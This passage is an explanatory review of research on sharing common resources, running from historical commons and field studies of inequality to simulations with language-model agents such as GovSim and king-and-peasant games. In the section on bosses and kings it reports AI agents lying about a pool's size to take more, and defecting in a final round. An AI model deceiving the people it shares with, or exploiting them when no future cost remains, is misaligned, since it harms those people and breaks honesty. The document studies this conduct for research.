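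Historical records can include the end of a commons, but they have gaps. One European collection covers about 900 commons, and historians have studied the rules of 18 of them closely, ten in the Netherlands and eight in the UK. All 18 lasted at least 200 years, and their members changed the rules at least three times. Changes were frequent at first, then rare, then frequent again shortly before the commons dissolved. Historians attribute the late changes to nineteenth-century taxes and pressure to privatise the land.

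Researchers tested this explanation with an agent-based model similar to the voting model described earlier, with 100 agents and monthly time steps. Without outside shocks, the agents changed their rules often at first and rarely afterwards. Sudden losses of 20% to 70% of the resource made little difference to this pattern. A permanent tax that began after more than 300 simulated years produced the late burst of changes, followed by collapse.

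The collapse is partly built into the model, because a run ends when too many agents are poor and the tax makes them poorer every month. In further runs, commons lasted longer if they had more rules without fines (a correlation of 0.68) or if they met every six months rather than less often. Both results agree with what historians had proposed for the Dutch commons.

The simulation can't show how inequality affected these commons, because its agents all have equal land and power. But it does offer a reason for their failure that is unrelated to differences among members. If unequal commons in the UK disappeared early, then before blaming inequality a historian would have to check whether they had also paid more tax.

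### Looking for the U-shape

In the two-period fishery, medium inequality is the worst for conservation. The field studies give only partial support for this pattern.

| Setting | Outcome | As inequality rises | Fits the U-shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 irrigated areas, India | Upkeep of channels | Gets worse | No |
| The same areas | Quarrels over water | Rise, then fall | Yes |
| 54 canal systems, Mexico | Upkeep of canals | Gets worse once the choice of rules is included | Not clearly |
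| 123 village projects, Pakistan | Upkeep | Gets worse, then better | Yes |
| 27 irrigation systems, 15 countries | Rule-following and upkeep | Get worse | No |
| 318 ejidos, Mexico | Forest loss | Falls | No |
| 54 forest communities, India | Cooperation | Can be lower at very high inequality | No |

The projects that Asim Khwaja studied in the mountains of northern Pakistan, which include roads as well as canals, fit the theory best. Their upkeep followed a U-shape, falling and then rising as inequality in land or in project benefits increased. The Mexican forests differ most from the theory. Alix-Garcia tested for a curve and found no significant one, so medium inequality did not seem to be worse for forests than equality.

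None of these studies tests the fishery model directly. Most concern larger groups that already have rules, and many measure maintenance rather than harvesting. A U-shape in road upkeep may instead arise because a large landowner is willing to pay for repairs.

A U-shape is also hard to detect. Researchers usually look for one by adding the square of the Gini coefficient to the statistical model. Suppose upkeep equals 10 − 8G + 8G², where G is the Gini coefficient. Upkeep falls from 10 at perfect equality to 8 at a Gini of 0.5, then rises again. If nearly all the villages in a sample have a Gini below 0.5, the data show only a decline, and the estimate of any later rise depends on a few very unequal villages. This might explain why Bardhan and colleagues, citing a later version of Khwaja's study that covers 132 projects, describe the effect of inequality simply as negative.

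## AI agents as harvesters

Researchers can easily rerun a simulation with the land divided differently, which they can't do with a real forest, but simulated agents follow only the decision rules that a modeller wrote. Since 2024, some researchers have instead described a shared resource in plain English to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and asked how much it would harvest.

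### Ten tonnes each

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced the best-known of these simulations, GovSim, in 2024. Five agents, each running on its own copy of the same language model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Every month each agent privately chooses a catch. The agents then see what everyone took and can discuss it. If less than 5 tonnes remain, the stock collapses. Otherwise it doubles, up to 100 tonnes. A run lasts up to twelve months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for shepherds on a pasture and for factory owners who pollute.

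If the five agents together take H tonnes from a full lake, the remaining 100 − H tonnes double to 200 − 2H. The lake is full again if this is at least 100, so H can be at most 50, or 10 tonnes each. If each agent takes 11, the next three months start with 90, 70 and 30 tonnes. In the fourth month the agents empty the lake by taking the last 30 tonnes, which brings their total catch to 195 tonnes, compared with 600 in a year at 10 each.

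According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups in the original study failed to preserve the resource. Only the largest models, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, lasted all twelve months. Smaller models lasted longer if they were told that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setup and confirmed both results. Large models succeeded with or without the hint, while smaller ones failed without it. The small models may therefore have failed partly through mistakes about how the stock grows, like the laboratory groups that agreed on the wrong harvest.

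Curvo and colleagues also grouped a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, and report that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave the same way. The agents differed in ability, but they all had the same rights and started with nothing.

Newer models don't reliably solve the problem either. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 150 games with Qwen3.5-35B in which the agents couldn't talk. With ordinary instructions, the groups lasted an average of 26.5% of the twelve monthly rounds, or just over three months. The average was 46.5% when the agents were fishers, 21.3% when they were shepherds and 11.7% when they were factory owners, although the three versions have the same arithmetic. Asking agents to predict what the others would do and respond to it raised the overall average only to 32.2%. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent who expects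 the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Asking agents instead to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the task raised the average to 85.2%.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral families. Each agent needed 7 units a round from a shared lake to survive, and in some runs the agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When the lake could supply 50 units a round, more than the 35 the group needed, every agent survived all twelve rounds in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them. This difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, hardly any group kept all its agents alive, with or without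 laws.

These studies do not include the strongest models of late 2026, but better reasoning alone may not make agents cooperate. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites public goods experiments in which it did not reliably do so.

### Bosses and kings

All GovSim agents have the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent in a group of four power over the others, based on a laboratory experiment by James Cox, James Walker and Elinor Ostrom. The agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds and take money from it in multiples of $3. After each round, the remaining money doubles, up to $120, but the pool is lost if less than $12 remains.

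An agent earns 1 for every $3 it takes, and each agent also earns a quarter of what remains in the pool. Taking $3 therefore raises an agent's earnings by 0.25 that round and lowers the other three agents' combined earnings by 2.25. A full pool recovers if the group takes no more than $60. If each agent takes $15, each earns 5 from its harvest and 15 from the pool, or 20 a round.

Borah compared four games:

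- In the symmetric game, four citizens choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each.
- In the boss game, three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
- In the king game, the last agent has no limit and can take everything that the three peasants leave.
- In the game with misrepresentation, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and can lie about it.

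Eleven models played each game five times, with the same model in all four roles. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Symmetric | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
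| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models (of 55 runs) | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |
| Average Gini coefficient of earnings | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Compared with the symmetric game, the survival rate fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. Borah's measure of equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, fell by 4.3%, 14.6% and 28.6% respectively. When Grok-4.1 played with a king who could lie, the king took the whole pool in the first round, so earnings had a Gini coefficient of 0.75, the highest possible in a group of four.

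The pool often survived a boss because the workers took less. GPT-5's boss took about $30 every round, while each of the three workers took about $9. The total of $57 was just within the sustainable limit, but the boss earned about 25.8 a round and each worker 18.8. The poorer players in the eight-player laboratory game also cut back when the richer ones took more. A shared resource can therefore last under an unequal arrangement because the weaker members give up income.

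Selfishness alone doesn't explain why so many kings emptied the pool. If the peasants take $15 each, $75 is left. A king who takes it all earns 25 once and nothing afterwards, while one who takes $15 earns 20 every round. The king is in nearly the same position as the richer fisher in the two-period fishery, who conserves alone because most of the later catch will be theirs. Yet GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of $72.60 in the first round, which ended the game, even though the same model gave a sustainable harvest in all 50 questions when Borah tested it separately. The six models that took these tests also nearly always recognised that restraint earns more over several rounds, but they did not act on this as kings.

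Borah examined lying in six models. Kings who could misstate the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it, which encouraged the peasants to harvest less. With these models, the pool did not collapse detectably sooner than under a king who couldn't lie, but the king who could lie ended up with more of it.

GPT-4o's kings cooperated most reliably, but only until the last round. They typically took about $20 in each of the first eleven rounds and about $75 in the twelfth. Their written reasoning in the last round was that sustainability no longer mattered. This complicates Borah's comparison with people. In the laboratory experiment, human kings took $18.16 on average, close to the $17.40 that GPT-4o's kings took in their first round. But people played only one round, so they held back with nothing to gain later, whereas GPT-4o's kings had eleven more rounds to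 play. The final round is more comparable, and in it GPT-4o's kings took about four times as much as the human kings.

The words "king" and "peasant" might have led the models to act out a story. Borah replaced them with neutral labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the results hardly changed. However, the king's standard instructions also mention that the king may take everything that remains, which could itself suggest doing so.

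Five runs per game is a small sample, and for some models it amounts to even fewer independent tests. Borah set the models to choose their most likely answer each time, so Gemini-3.1-Flash's five king games all had the same outcome, and its perfect record is closer to one success than to five. GPT-4o's record is somewhat more reliable, because four of its five king games still survived when Borah added more randomness.

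### Power and endowments

A boss has no larger endowment than a worker, but moves last and knows what everyone else took. The king also has a larger capacity to harvest, which is a kind of endowment, but nobody else gives up any capacity, so the group as a whole can take more. Because the king game changes both position and total capacity, it can't show the effect of dividing the same capacity less equally.

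An experimenter could test the effect of unequal endowments alone by letting all four agents choose at the same time and changing their limits from $30 each to $20 for two agents and $40 for the other two. No known study has done this with language-model agents. The result could differ from that of the AI kings, which nearly always made things worse, because unequal endowments had mixed effects in laboratory experiments with people.

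Power over rules may also have different effects from power over the harvest. In one of Rehm's experiments with the shrunken lake, groups survived intact in 15% of runs when a single agent could pass laws without a vote, compared with 2.5% under majority voting. The difference was not significant, but there was no sign that this kind of power did harm. Majorities usually rejected laws to remove a named agent, even when the lake couldn't feed everyone.

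### Learning how to share

Inequality also depends on how a group divides what it produces. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) trained an AI planner to make this division. The simulated harvesters are simple agents that copy more successful neighbours, and only the planner learns.

The simulation is more like a public goods game than a fishery. Each of the 50 agents on a network hosts a pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to every pool they belong to, each pool grows by half, up to a limit, and the planner divides the contents among the members. An agent with d neighbours needs at least d + 1 units to cooperate, so a very poor agent can't contribute.

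Both of the obvious sharing rules fail. If every member gets an equal share, defectors do better than cooperators, and cooperation falls to almost nothing. If shares are proportional to contributions, defectors receive nothing, become too poor to cooperate and cannot recover. Cooperation then stays at about 50%, and the Gini coefficient reaches about 0.65. On networks with hubs, the trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% within 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

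Oin and colleagues could closely approximate the planner's choices by mixing the two rules and sometimes reserving a share for the host of the pool. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the mixture was about 40% equal sharing when a pool's members were very poor, but only 1% once they had a moderate amount. In a pool of five, a defector who isn't the host would receive about 8% of the contents in the first case and 0.2% in the second. The planner kept poor agents able to cooperate, then made their share depend mostly on contributing.

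On networks with hubs, the planner sometimes reserved more of a pool for its host if the host had only two neighbours. It mostly rewarded contributions in pools hosted by agents with a moderate number of neighbours, and shared more equally in pools around hubs when their members were rich. Poorly connected agents received much more than they would have under equal sharing, and hubs much less. This is the opposite of the allocation that increased cooperation in the simulations, where the best-connected agents received the largest share, perhaps because agents in those simulations could not become too poor to contribute.

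The planner did less well in unfamiliar conditions. On newly generated random and small-world networks (mostly local connections with a few long-distance ones), run for 20,000 steps instead of the 200 used in training, cooperation rose at first and then declined while inequality grew. The researchers derived a simpler rule from the planner's choices, based on members' wealth and the host's number of neighbours, and it held up better.

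The planner also depended on human-designed rules to get started. Seven of eight training runs succeeded with three such rules as teachers, while none of the eight runs without teachers did. Inequality fell too, but the researchers could not guarantee this because they rewarded the planner only for the agents' average wealth. All the harvesters are simulated and follow the same imitation rule, so the results don't show whether people would accept a planner that gives their neighbours different terms.

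### Farmers on the Amu Darya

Language models can also help build a simulation. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) combines them with a method that breaks a complicated system into small games, estimates the payoffs by simulation and then looks for a Nash equilibrium. The paper applies the combined method to irrigation and fishing along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia.

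Shi and colleagues simulated 100 years in which nine households decide each year how many fields to irrigate. Upstream households get water first, while downstream households are closer to a lake where they can fish if enough water reaches it. The simulations used four methods. In the first, farmers followed fixed rules, and in the second, a language model chose for each farmer. In the third, a language model also turned the situation into games between neighbours and picked the strategies. In the fourth, an expert wrote more realistic payoffs for these games and a standard program found the equilibrium.

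Without any tax, the expert's version produced a tragedy of the commons. Only three upstream households prospered, and the rest fell into debt within ten years. The version that relied on the language model throughout left downstream households even worse off, because the model kept choosing to plant fields that they couldn't afford. When the expert added a moderate tax on water use to the payoffs, every household both farmed and fished, and their wealth after 100 years ranged from about 4,040 to 4,620 units. Downstream households then did better than upstream ones because they had access to the lake.

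Telling the language models to be altruistic helped less. For all three models tested, at least one household was still in debt after 100 years. Shi and colleagues conclude that changing the payoffs works better than describing a character in the instructions. But their comparison changes both the incentive and the decision-maker, because the equilibrium program is built to respond to a tax, while a language model may ignore its instructions. A closer test would be to tell the language-model farmers about the same tax.

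The order of the households along the river matters in all of these versions, but their wealth changes because each year's income affects how many fields they can plant the next year. So, like the king game, the simulation can't isolate the effect of unequal endowments.

### What the models have already read

Language-model agents can negotiate, explain their choices and propose laws that the modeller never thought of, all of which are hard to write as rules. They also react to details of a scenario that equations leave out. This makes them useful for generating ideas about how a group might govern a resource, and for finding out how AI agents would behave if people let them manage one.

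They are much weaker evidence about people. Language models have probably read Hardin, Ostrom and many textbook accounts of the tragedy of the commons, and newer ones may have read the GovSim paper, including its sustainable harvest. Whether an agent takes 10 tonnes or everything, it may be repeating what it has read, while a villager who holds back may be thinking of next year's food or a neighbour's opinion.

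Small changes in wording can have large effects on how agents behave. In Rehm's experiments, adding a single sentence could raise the rate at which agents voted to remove themselves from the group from 2.5% to 91%. Borah also cites SimBench, which compares language models with twenty sets of data on human behaviour. Even the strongest models matched people only modestly.

Groups of copies of one model are also a poor way to study differences among harvesters. Van Klingeren's human groups mixed player types, but five copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Yuan and colleagues note that even different models tend to behave alike. Giving the copies different personalities in their instructions adds variety, but the modeller then decides what the differences are, as in a rule-based simulation.

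Researchers could make agents less likely to rely on memory by changing the growth rule and the story so that an agent can't recognise the game. They could also ask models to predict the results of experiments published after the models' training ended. Milam and Monaco's 2026 experiment would suit models trained before it appeared, because a model that has learned only the theory should fail to predict the gap between rich and poor players' harvests.
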